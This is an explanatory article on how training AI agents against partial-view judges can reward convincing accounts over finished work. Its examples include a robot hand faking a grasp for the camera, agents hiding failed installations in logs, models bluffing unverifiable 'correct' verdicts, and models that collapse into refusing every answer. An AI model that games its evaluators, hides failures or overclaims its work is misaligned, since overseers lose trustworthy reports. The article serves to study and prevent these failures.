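# Agents that must show their work to evaluators, and the incentives that creates

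## What does it mean for an agent to show its work to a judge?

An AI agent is a computer system that takes a series of actions to complete a task, such as moving through a game, editing files or browsing the web. For many tasks, a person or another AI model then has to judge whether the agent succeeded. The judge usually sees only part of what happened, such as a video, a picture or a written report. When developers train the agent on the judge's verdicts, they push it towards whatever the judge approves of. That may be good work or poor work presented well, and developers can't tell which from the verdict alone.

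A 2021 competition in Minecraft, a video game about exploring and building in a world of blocks, separates the two unusually clearly. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan. Entrants had to build agents for four tasks: find a cave, make a waterfall, pen up a pair of farm animals, and build a house in a village. Each task had a short English description and no programmed score, because the organisers wanted goals that are hard to write down as code. To rank the agents, they showed people two videos of different agents starting in the same world and asked which had done the task better. TrueSkill, a rating system similar in purpose to chess ratings, turned thousands of these choices into scores.

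Two of the tasks required the agent to build something and then show it. On the *MakeWaterfall* page of AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the competition, the organisers asked the agent to build a beautiful waterfall, then move to a good spot and take a scenic picture of it. Minecraft has no camera, so the agent took the picture by throwing a snowball. The throw ended the episode, and the agent's view at that moment counted as the photograph. For the village house, the organisers' proposal describes only the construction, but AIcrowd's *BuildVillageHouse* page adds a brief tour, in which the agent spins round slowly to show all the walls and the roof. Competitors and judges worked from the same descriptions.

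### The waterfall and the robot hand

The organisers gave entrants a simple agent to improve on, built by behavioural cloning, which means training a network to predict from the picture on the screen what a human player did next. On the waterfall task, this agent went near existing waterfalls and rarely made one. Shah and colleagues wrote that this was presumably because placing water is a tiny fraction of the actions in the human demonstrations. Most of the footage shows people walking around hills, so a network can match nearly all of it and still miss the one click that makes the waterfall. AIcrowd also noted on the competition's main page that the agent had no memory. It therefore had little to go on in telling a waterfall it had made from a natural one.

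This agent learned by imitating people, and no judge's verdict entered its training. Its behaviour therefore illustrates the gap between the two halves of the task, but it isn't evidence of what reward does to an agent. The agent also did poorly with the judges, who watched whole videos and not just the last frame. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, give it a normalised score of −0.43 on the waterfall task, against 2.81 for the winner. Most other entries scored near the baseline.

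*Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022) describes how the winning team scripted making the waterfall and showing it as separate steps by hand: place the water, walk forward, turn around, throw the snowball. In the team's own small test, judges preferred this agent's waterfall attempts to those of human players in 70% of direct comparisons. The team attributes this to human players not always being able or willing to do the task as described. The second-placed team relied on learning alone and gave its agent a memory. The agent learned to stay near the waterfall after placing it and end the episode there instead of wandering off. According to the retrospective, this often determined whether an attempt succeeded.

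An agent can also do the work but show it badly. In *BEDD*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) analysed judgements from the 2022 contest and found one entry that made waterfalls at close to the human rate but chose poor locations and took poor pictures. Human players sometimes failed to show their work too. In a few of their demonstrations, the player finishes a waterfall and then stares at it for three minutes until the time runs out.

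Plain imitation has made little progress on the task since. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a cloned agent that started from a large network pretrained on Minecraft play, and it succeeded at the waterfall in 0% of runs. Their own method, which generates a video of what should happen next and learns which actions bring it about, succeeded in 36%, or 45% when it also used recorded human actions. People succeeded in 100%. Ryu and colleagues attribute imitation's failures to drift, in which small errors carry the agent into situations that the demonstrations do not cover. So the rarity of the water-placing click may only partly explain why imitation fails.

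Human judgement did drive the training in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), where researchers trained simulated robots by showing a person two short clips and asking which came closer to the goal. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it. This could happen without any intention to deceive, because the training favoured movements that people picked, and people picked what looked like a grasp. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. OpenAI reports this as a single example and doesn't say how often such behaviour arose, so it shows that the behaviour can happen but is little evidence of how common it is.

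### How a judgement becomes a reward

Much later work builds on the training method behind that example. At each step $t$, an agent receives an observation $o_t$, such as what is on the screen, and takes an action $a_t$. In ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), the environment then returns a number $r_t$, the reward, such as points in a game. The training procedure adjusts the agent towards behaviour that earned more reward over time.

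When no program can produce the reward, a person could in principle supply it at every step. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, rule this out on cost, because RL systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They collect a modest number of human choices instead, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. Call its estimate of the reward $\hat r$. Given two clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, the model assigns this probability to a person preferring the first:

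$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

If the two clips have the same total estimated reward, the formula gives a 50% chance that the person prefers the first. If the first clip's total is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts $\hat r$ until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues also assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make some errors even when the right answer is obvious. Meanwhile, the agent trains against $\hat r$ as if it were a real reward. Its new behaviour supplies new clips, and people compare some of those.

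If people choose clips of the robot hand faking a grasp as often as clips of a real one, fitting $\hat r$ to their choices pushes the two towards the same score. The formula has no term for whether the object is in the hand. This follows from how $\hat r$ is constructed, but there are also more general reasons why a reward of this kind can favour appearances.

The method is now commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI later applied it to language models, which are networks that produce text. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a model wrote candidate summaries and people chose the better of two. Researchers then trained a reward model on those choices and used it to improve the summarizing model.

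Language models can also act as judges. A developer gives the model the task, the agent's output and perhaps a marking guide, and asks for a verdict. This is faster and cheaper than hiring people, but like a person, a model can base its verdict only on the material it is given.

### Result, record and account

That material can be of three kinds.

- The *result* is the state of things the agent leaves behind. Water now runs down the hillside, or it does not.
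- The *record* is the log of what the agent did and saw: keys pressed and frames displayed in a game, or commands, opened files and program outputs in an office task. Software outside the agent normally writes it.
- The *account* is whatever the agent presents about its work, whether a picture, a tour, an argument or a final report. The agent determines what goes into it.

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a program. The result is the changed program and how it behaves when run. The record lists every command and its output. The account is the closing message, in which the agent might say that the bug is fixed and all the tests pass. A judge who has only the message must take that on trust. A judge with the record can check whether the agent ran the tests, and one with the program can run them.

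The BASALT judges saw both the agent's account and much of the record behind it, because the photograph was the end of a video that showed everything leading up to it. The 2022 judging form, which Milani and colleagues reproduce, makes use of both. Judges answer whether the player created a waterfall and, separately, whether the video ends on a waterfall that the player built. They then choose which player took the better picture, with instructions to answer "Draw" if neither photographed a waterfall of its own making. An agent that photographs natural scenery gains nothing on those questions. The picture is part of what the judges grade, while the house tour only helps them inspect the house, since none of the form's questions about the house concerns the tour itself.

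The robot hand is a less clear example of an agent showing its work, because it wrote no report and took no picture. Its judges watched through a camera that it did not operate, but its movements determined what they could see from that angle. An agent can shape a view of the result as well as a description of it, if the view is narrow enough.

Chain of thought, the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers or acts, is another awkward case. Developers usually store this text with the rest of the log, so it looks like part of the record, but the agent wrote it. The log shows that the model produced those words, but not whether they describe what led to the action. A judge who treats the reasoning as evidence of good work is therefore relying on the agent's own account.

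### Why anyone asks for an account

Evaluators ask for more than results and records, even though these are harder to fake, mainly because their time is limited. OpenAI's researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 human comparisons. These took less than an hour, while the robot went through some 70 hours of simulated experience, more than anyone could have watched in that time. The people in Christiano and colleagues' experiments saw clips one to two seconds long and typically answered within three to five seconds. But on the Atari game Qbert, an agent failed to learn to beat the first level from human feedback, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of that game are confusing.

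Whole tasks take longer to review. The organisers of the 2022 BASALT contest expected each comparison to take 15 minutes, but judges took 5.12 minutes on average. In the house-building task, they spent about 375 seconds comparing two attempts, while a human player needed 391 seconds on average to build one house. Some agents may have stopped early, and some judges may have skipped ahead. Milani and colleagues report that the 3,049 comparisons still took 273 hours of work and cost nearly $15,000, for tasks that a person finishes in minutes. When a job runs for hours or days, a judge who replays the record spends much of the time that the agent was supposed to save, so a one-page report becomes very attractive.

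A program could check the result when the goal is exact, as when a calculation has one right answer, but it cannot easily judge whether a waterfall is beautiful or a house matches its neighbours. Milani and colleagues count right mouse clicks as a rough measure of how many blocks a player placed, but they warn against training an agent on such counts, because it can easily exploit them by clicking a lot. Some results are also hard for the judge to find or take in without help. A waterfall may be anywhere on a mountain, and a picture at least shows the judge where to look.

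So the judge sees only part of what the agent did, and the agent's score depends on that part. Shah and colleagues accepted this in their contest proposal. They wrote that raters might overlook what mattered or give weight to what did not, but that entrants "should be optimizing for how the raters will judge their agents". In real applications, they added, someone would also have to make sure that the ratings track real value.

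## Why would training reward a convincing account instead of finished work?

The agent from the earlier example again has to fix a bug, but this time a judge reads its closing message and looks over the code. Each approval gives the agent a reward of 1. A real attempt at the fix subtracts $k$ from the agent's total reward and succeeds with probability $p$. For a language model in training, $k$ might be a penalty on long outputs, or the reward lost on other work that a time limit then rules out.

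The judge approves finished work with probability $a$ and an honest admission of failure with probability $c$. If the agent bluffs by presenting unfinished work as finished, the judge approves it with probability $f$, the judge's false positive rate.

Start with an agent whose bug is still there. Bluffing earns it $f$ on average and admitting failure earns it $c$, so admitting failure pays only when

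$$c > f.$$

The difficulty of the task makes no difference here, and neither does the approval rate for finished work.

Now consider whether the agent should try at all. As long as $f$ is larger than $c$, an agent that skips the work and bluffs earns $f$. An agent that tries, and bluffs if it fails, earns $pa + (1-p)f - k$. Trying is the better choice when that exceeds $f$, which simplifies to

$$p(a-f) > k.$$

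Let $a = 0.9$, $f = 0.4$, $c = 0.1$ and $k = 0.05$. A finished fix earns 0.5 more than a bluff, so trying is worthwhile once the chance of success, $p$, exceeds 0.1. Admitting failure is never the best choice. If the judge is easier to convince and $f$ rises to 0.8, a finished fix earns only 0.1 more than a bluff, and $p$ has to exceed 0.5. Once $f$ passes 0.85, trying isn't worthwhile even if success is certain.

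For a task with a 30% chance of success, the average payoffs are:

| What the agent does | $f = 0.4$ | $f = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and bluffs if it fails | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Tries, and admits it if it fails | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Skips the work and bluffs | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Skips the work and admits it | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With the stricter judge, an agent gets the most reward by working on every task and misreporting every failure. A developer who saw it working hard would be wrong to conclude that its reports are reliable. With the lenient judge, skipping the work gets the most reward, but only by 0.02, a difference that might be too small to matter in noisy training. Training can push the agent towards the higher-reward choice without the agent calculating any of these rewards.

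Hard tasks and easily convinced judges therefore weaken the incentive to work, while candour about failure depends on whether $c$ is larger than $f$. Making the tasks easier gives the agent more reason to try but no more reason to admit failure. Raising $c$ can make admission pay, but once $c$ is larger than $f$, raising it further weakens the incentive to try, because an agent that skips the work can earn $c$ by saying so. In the first example, raising $c$ to 0.5 makes admission worthwhile and moves the threshold for trying from 0.1 to 0.125. Raising $c$ to 0.86 would leave the agent with no reason to try any task. Catching more bluffs avoids this conflict. With $f$ at 0.05 and $c$ still at 0.1, admitting failure pays, and so does trying at any $p$ above about 0.06.

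*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found that current agents often present incomplete work as complete. The arithmetic alone can't show that rewards of this kind are the cause.

The example also treats all unfinished work alike, but a failed attempt usually looks better than no attempt. Suppose the judge approves a bluff 50% of the time if there is plausible code behind it and 40% of the time if there is none. The agent then scores higher by putting effort into plausible code for the judge to see, even when it has no chance of fixing the bug, because 0.5 minus 0.05 for the effort is still more than 0.4.

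### Paying for the part that can be measured

Economists had studied this kind of misdirected effort in human workers long before. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone when only some parts of the job can be measured. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking to drill the skills on the test. A factory that pays by the piece has a similar problem if counting the pieces is easier than checking their quality.

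In the model, a teacher chooses how much effort to put into teaching basic skills, $t_1$, and higher-order thinking, $t_2$, at a private cost $C(t_1, t_2)$. The employer sees only a noisy measure of $t_1$ and pays a fixed wage plus $\alpha$ for each measured unit. The two kinds of teaching are substitutes if more effort on one makes effort on the other more costly, for example when both take time from the same working hours. If they are substitutes, raising $\alpha$ draws effort away from higher-order thinking, which earns the teacher nothing extra.

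Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be what one more unit of each kind of teaching is worth to the employer. If the measurement is exact and the teacher still does some of both, the best rate of pay is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

The fraction, built from second derivatives of the cost, is the amount of unmeasured teaching that one more unit of measured teaching displaces. So the employer should pay what the measured teaching is worth, minus the value of what it displaces. If a unit of test preparation is worth 1 and displaces half a unit of other teaching worth 2 per unit, the best rate is zero, even though the employer can measure test preparation perfectly. If the measurement is noisy and the teacher dislikes risk, the best rate moves closer to zero, unless it is already zero.

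How much the employer should pay for test results depends on the sign of $C_{12}$. If practice in basic skills makes higher-order thinking easier to teach, the two are complements, $C_{12}$ is negative, and the employer should pay more for test results than they are worth alone. The same distinction applies to an agent that has to show its work. Writing tests for a program gives a judge something to look at and also helps the agent find bugs, whereas polishing the final report mostly takes time away from fixing them.

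Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme example is a home-improvement contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done without attention to detail is worthless. The contractor doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours, and each hour takes the same effort whichever part of the job it goes to. With a fixed wage, the contractor is willing to divide those hours as the homeowner asks. Even the smallest bonus for punctuality makes it more profitable to spend every hour on finishing on time. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

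A fixed wage doesn't carry over well to AI training. It works for the contractor because the contractor already has some willingness to do a proper job, and the homeowner only has to avoid undermining it. An agent that receives the same reward whatever it does has nothing to learn from, so it keeps the habits earlier training gave it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the work into two jobs, one for easily measured tasks with strong incentives and another for the rest with weak incentives. Developers can copy that more easily, provided that the tasks can be separated.

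In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI. They treat an agent's work as having many qualities, only some of which the evaluation covers. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among all these qualities, guided partly by the evaluation and partly by the developer's real aims. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts less effort into the uncovered qualities than the developer would choose.

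Suppose an agent divides its effort between two equally important qualities, only one of which the evaluation measures, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluation and the real aims influence the agent equally, it spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality instead of 50%. That quality improves by about 26%, but the total of the two falls by about 5%. A developer who looks only at the measured quality would see a clear success.

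Wang and Huang also argue that the uncovered share grows as agents gain tools, because tools can interact in pairs. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. If a steady fraction of these pairs adds a new quality that needs its own check, and spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the covered share shrinks towards zero. Running the finished program can expose faults in many interactions at once, so the number of pairs probably overstates the problem for work whose result is easy to test.

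### A judge who sees only the log

In the bug-fixing example, the judge's error rate $f$ was simply given. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, derive the judge's errors from what the judge can't see. Let $\vec s$ stand for everything that happened in a run and $\vec o$ for the part that the judge observed. The true value of the run, by the judge's own standards, is $G(\vec s)$. Since the judge has only $\vec o$, the judge considers which runs could have produced it, gives each a probability $B(\vec s' \mid \vec o)$, and scores the observation by the average:

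$$G_{\text{obs}} = \sum_{\vec s'} B(\vec s' \mid \vec o)\, G(\vec s').$$

The judge then chooses between pairs of runs much as in Christiano and colleagues' formula, but using believed values instead of true ones. Lang and colleagues show that if each run always produces the same observation, a reward model fitted to enough of these choices learns $G_{\text{obs}}$. Training therefore searches for the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) that looks best to this judge on average. $J_{\text{obs}}$ is a policy's average believed value, and $J$ is its average true value.

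A judge can overestimate or underestimate a run, and Lang and colleagues use these two errors to define two failures. Both definitions compare the policy that training favours with a reference policy, here the truly best one.

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the judge overestimates the favoured policy by more, on average, than the reference, and that the favoured policy looks better as a result.
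- *Overjustification* means that the judge underestimates the favoured policy by less, but that its true value is lower. The agent has paid a real cost to impress the judge.

One example of overjustification is a PhD student who meets with an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. If the student describes last week's work for the full hour instead, the advisor is better informed, but they get less done.

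The main theorem applies when the policy that looks best isn't truly best and the truly best one doesn't look best. The best-looking policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. For any policy, the judge's average overestimate minus its average underestimate equals the policy's apparent value minus its true value, $J_{\text{obs}} - J$. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the difference grows, which can happen only if the judge overestimates more or underestimates less.

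The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens or how much value is lost. A policy counts as deceptively inflating because of the errors it produces in the judge, whether or not the agent intends or represents those errors.

### Hiding a failed installation

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. The judge sees only a log. If the agent tries CUDA, it can log normally or add an instruction that discards error messages, so that a failure doesn't show up in the log. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses 1 more because the user would rather know.

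Suppose the log records that the drivers were installed and contains nothing about CUDA. The agent may have stopped there, which is worth 1, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error, which is worth −5. A judge who thinks these equally likely gives the log a score of −2, while a failure shown in the log scores −4. Hiding a failure therefore makes the true outcome worse by 1 but raises the score by 2.

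The table gives the average values for that judge when CUDA installs half the time, and for a more suspicious judge when CUDA rarely installs.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value (50% success) | Believed value (50% suspicion) | True value (10% success) | Believed value (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA, logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
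| Tries CUDA, hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the 50% case, honest logging has the highest true value, 3.5, but training favours hiding errors because the judge values it at 4.5. This is deceptive inflation, and the judge overestimates the hiding policy by 1.5. Honest logging would score higher if the judge, on seeing a log with errors hidden, thought a failure more than five-sixths likely. The general threshold is $5/(5+h)$, where $h$ is the penalty for hiding, so a judge who minds hidden failures more needs less suspicion to discourage them. Lang and colleagues ran simulations with a programmed judge and found that the switch to honest logging came where the formula predicted.

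In the 10% case, the agent should stop after the drivers, but the judge takes the short log for a probable cover-up and scores it at −4.4. The policy that looks best makes a CUDA attempt that will almost certainly fail and logs the failure in full. The full log gives the judge no reason to suspect a cover-up, but this overjustification leaves the user 3.5 points worse off. When CUDA has some chance of success but less than one in three, no level of suspicion makes ordinary RLHF choose the right policy, because making the judge less suspicious shifts the choice back to hiding.

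In a companion example, an agent has to install Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves no message, so a silent log could mean success or no attempt. If an attempt has a 50% chance of success, the true average value of a quiet attempt is 2, counting from the point where Python is installed. A judge who is 90% confident that silence means success values doing nothing at 4.5, so training favours doing nothing. The agent then gets credit for work it never did, without making a false statement. If the judge is only 10% confident, training favours installing NumPy with a long, detailed log that the user doesn't want.

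### When can the judge allow for what is hidden?

These results depend on how Lang and colleagues model the judge. They assume the judge assigns a probability to every run that could have produced an observation, computes the average value, and picks the run that looks better, with some random error. They admit real people don't do this, but expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. The judge's probabilities can be of any kind, but they stay fixed as the agent changes, and the judge doesn't know which policy produced the log.

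Lang and colleagues also leave out statements by the agent. Their model makes observations depend only on the state of the world, so it doesn't cover an agent that manages someone's savings and tells them the balance is rising. The theorem applies most directly to logs, camera footage and other partial views of the work. A written report gives the agent more freedom to mislead, which plausibly makes the problem worse, though the proof doesn't show this.

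If the judge knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons correctly about probabilities, the problem disappears on average. In the CUDA example with even odds, a judge who knows that the agent always tries and always hides errors can tell that a log without a CUDA message means the run failed. The judge's estimate of the value of hiding errors then falls from 4.5 to the true 3.0, below the 3.5 for honest logging. In more complicated settings, the judge can still be wrong about individual runs, but the errors cancel out. Lang and colleagues call this assumption about the judge unrealistic. A judge would need to know the agent's habits in advance and keep up as training changed them.

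A developer could instead correct for the judge's beliefs without changing them. If the developer knows that the judge took an empty log to mean success, it can credit the judge's approval to success rather than to the empty log. Lang and colleagues tried this in four settings with a programmed judge whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four, and the corrected version chose the right one in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the judge's choices there didn't contain enough information to determine which policy was right.

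In the CUDA example, the judge's choices don't give the developer enough information to work out the true values. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched error messages off, so the developer can infer only an average value for the two cases, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each one is. A reward model that gives an enormous value to success with messages off, and a correspondingly low value to success with messages on, fits the judge's choices perfectly, but an agent trained on it would still hide errors. In the NumPy example, the developer can work out the true values from the choices, and small mistakes about the judge's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values.

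The judge cannot always fix this by voting differently. Suppose a safe action always leads to a mediocre outcome, while a slightly risky one usually leads to an excellent outcome that looks identical but occasionally leads to a worse one that looks different. If the judge favours the look shared by the mediocre and excellent outcomes, the agent picks the safe action because it produces that look every time. If the judge favours the other look, the agent aims for the worse outcome. Neither vote leads the agent to take the risky action, even though it is the best option.

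Nobody could write down a person's probabilities for every possible run of a real task. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand is holding a ball. In OpenAI's robot-hand example, a developer who knew that the rater believed the hand held the ball could credit the approval to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the camera. This version also covers judges who see everything and still misread it, such as someone checking a proof that is too hard for them.

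The correction works if the rater's beliefs vary enough across observations to separate the features. If a rater's belief that the hand holds the ball is always as strong as their belief that the fingers are closed, we can't tell from the ratings which of the two the rater values. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to approximate people's beliefs, but they report no experiments. The training software would also need access to more of the run than the rater saw, because it has to distinguish a grasp from a hover before it can withhold credit for the hover.

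## How well must real work pay before a model stops bluffing?

The bug-fixing example used invented approval rates. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tried something similar with real training. They set the rewards for unchecked and proven claims, trained small language models on those rewards, and compared the results with a prediction made from the same rewards.

One task asks whether a short Python function is correct. The model can answer "buggy" and give a counterexample, an input that makes the function fail. A program can check this by running the function on that input. The model can also answer "correct", but tests can't confirm that, because the function may still fail on an input nobody tried. So "correct" earns a fixed reward $b$ whether or not it is true, while "buggy" earns $r$ if the counterexample works and nothing if it doesn't.

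For instance, one function should compute the $n$-th term of an arithmetic progression by adding $n-1$ steps to the first term, but the buggy version adds $n-2$. If the first term is 1 and the step is 2, the buggy version returns 7 for the fifth term instead of 9. That single call is a certificate, meaning evidence that a program can check.

The answer "correct" is right for a working function, but for a buggy one it is a bluff, a false answer that earns reward because nobody checks it. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same format for AI code reviewers, asking them for a verdict and a short program that prints an input meant to break the code.

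### Comparing answers within a group

Bottman and Oblomkov trained their models with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, eight in this case. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards for their group more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose that $k$ of $n$ answers about a buggy function are bluffs, and the other $n-k$ are attempts at a counterexample, each of which works with probability $p$. The group's expected average reward is

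$$\bar R = \frac{k\,b + (n-k)\,p\,r}{n}.$$

Subtracting this average from what each kind of answer earns gives

$$b - \bar R = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr), \qquad pr - \bar R = \frac{k}{n}\,(pr - b).$$

The fractions in front are positive whenever the group contains both kinds of answer. So training favours attempts if $pr$ is larger than $b$ and bluffs if it is smaller, whether one answer in eight is a bluff or seven are. The baseline prediction is that honesty survives when

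$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

One of the code models produced working counterexamples 73.5% of the time before this training ($p = 0.735$). With $b = 0.3$, the reward $r$ for a working counterexample would have to exceed about 0.41 for an attempt to earn more than $b$ on average. At $r = 0.51$, an attempt earns 0.375 on average, so $pr/b$ is 1.25.

If all eight answers are bluffs, each gets the average reward and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that has stopped attempting counterexamples therefore can't learn to attempt them again, even if they would now get a higher reward.

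C. K. Chow used the same comparison in 1970 to work out when a classifier should decline to answer. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues derived a related law for GRPO with unreliable checkers, in which training makes the model worse once the checker accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. Bottman and Oblomkov describe their threshold as that law with the payoff for an unverified claim in place of the false positive.

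The threshold also depends on whether the algorithm divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as standard GRPO does. Bottman and Oblomkov left this step out, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) do in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, because it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. When $r$ is barely above $b$ and every attempt in a group works, the rewards are almost equal, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns a negligible advantage for attempts into a large one. For one of their models, Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that the division would lower the threshold from 1 to about 0.77, but they did no training to test this.

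### Seven tests of the prediction

Most of the experiments use Datalog, a simple logic language. In each puzzle, the model gets some facts, some rules such as "if p1 and p2 hold, then p3 holds", and a goal, and must decide whether the goal follows. A proof can back up the answer "derivable", and a complete list of everything that follows can back up "underivable". A program can check both kinds of certificate, so a developer could reward only valid certificates. Models that Bottman and Oblomkov trained this way stayed 90–99.5% honest.

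The main experiments gave a reward of 0.6 for answering "derivable" without a valid proof, so that this answer would have the same role as "correct" in the code task. Honesty means the share of underivable puzzles that the model calls underivable, or of buggy functions that it calls buggy. A run survives if honesty is at least 60% at the end and collapses if it is at most 20%.

The Datalog model has 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and worked on puzzles with proofs two or three levels deep. At each depth, Bottman and Oblomkov also tested a "sharpened" version. They had first trained this version with rewards only for valid certificates, which raised $p$. The code models were a 3-billion-parameter coder from the Qwen family and the slightly larger Phi-3.5-mini.

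The seventh test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and school mathematics problems. A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer scored $-\lambda$. Adding $\lambda$ to all three rewards doesn't change any comparison within a group, so this is equivalent to giving $1+\lambda$ for a right answer, $\lambda$ for "I don't know", and 0 for a wrong answer. The model's accuracy was $p = 70.1\%$, so the threshold is $\lambda = p/(1-p) = 2.34$. Above it, the model is predicted to say "I don't know" even when it could have answered.

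| Task and model | $p$ before training | All runs collapsed at $pr/b$ = | All runs survived at $pr/b$ = | Number of runs at each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, depth 2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 2 and 4 |
| Datalog, depth 2, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1 and 1 |
| Datalog, depth 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1 and 2 |
| Datalog, depth 3, sharpened | 0.77 | none found | 1.07 | 3 (survived) |
| Code, Qwen coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 1 and 1 |
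| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 1 and 1 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 2 and 1 |

No run above 1 collapsed, and predicting this required no fitted constant. The exact threshold is less certain, since many of the entries rest on a single run, and on code it could be anywhere between 0.95 and 2. A more direct test held the payoffs fixed and changed $p$. With $r$ at 1.39 times $b$, the ordinary depth-3 model survived in none of three runs, while the sharpened one survived in all three.

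In the mathematics task, a penalty four times the threshold made the model answer "I don't know" to at least 99% of problems, including every one it had solved in all eight tries before training. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar collapse for training that penalises errors.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) independently arrived at the same comparison in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. Their agent could earn 1 for solving a maze or a smaller reward for walking to a safe square nearby. When the smaller reward was 0.3 or more, the agent soon went to the safe square every time. The agent learned something useful when the smaller reward was below its success rate in the maze.

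Arora and colleagues attribute the collapse to a training signal that fades once nearly all answers are alike, and changed the training objective so that the signal persists. In competition mathematics, their most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate was 3.1 percentage points lower than with ordinary training. So payoffs that would cause a collapse under GRPO won't necessarily cause one under another algorithm.

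### Why some runs recover

Two of the ranges in the table lie entirely below 1, where honesty should collapse according to the prediction. This is possible because the success rate, $p$, can change during training. On depth-2 Datalog at $pr/b = 0.95$, $p$ started at 0.77 and needed to reach about 0.81 for attempts to earn more reward on average than bluffs. Honesty fell sharply at first in all four runs, to lows of 6–48%, but after 160 training steps it had recovered to 68–85% and $p$ had risen to 0.86–0.87.

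Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. Bluffs crowd out attempts, but the remaining attempts get better because an attempt earns something only if its certificate is valid. Honesty recovers if the success rate passes $b/r$ while attempts are still common, but not if attempts disappear first.

To test this explanation, they ran a control called a lottery. When the model answered "underivable", it earned $r$ with probability 0.77, whether or not its certificate was valid. The average reward at the start was therefore the same as with the checker, but getting better at the task earned the model nothing extra. All four lottery runs at 0.95 collapsed to 1% honesty or less. Across nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checked runs survived and two ended between survival and collapse.

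The two lottery runs above the threshold, at 1.07 and 3.0, both survived, so random rewards don't cause collapse by themselves. At the end, their certificates were valid 77% of the time, against 86% and 87% in the matching checked runs. This was worth measuring because Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training on rewards unrelated to the right answer can improve some models' mathematics.

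The success rate could also have risen because the model stopped attempting hard puzzles. To check, Bottman and Oblomkov looked up how well the original model did on the same puzzles. At the end of the checked runs at 0.95, the model's attempts were valid 12 percentage points more often than the original model's. About 11 of those points came from better answers and 1 from easier puzzles.

The checker can only prevent collapse in runs that start close to the threshold. At 0.80, every depth-2 run collapsed. At 0.93, one of two survived, although they had looked alike for the first 30 steps. In a simulation fitted to other runs, the outcome was uncertain between about 0.92 and 0.95.

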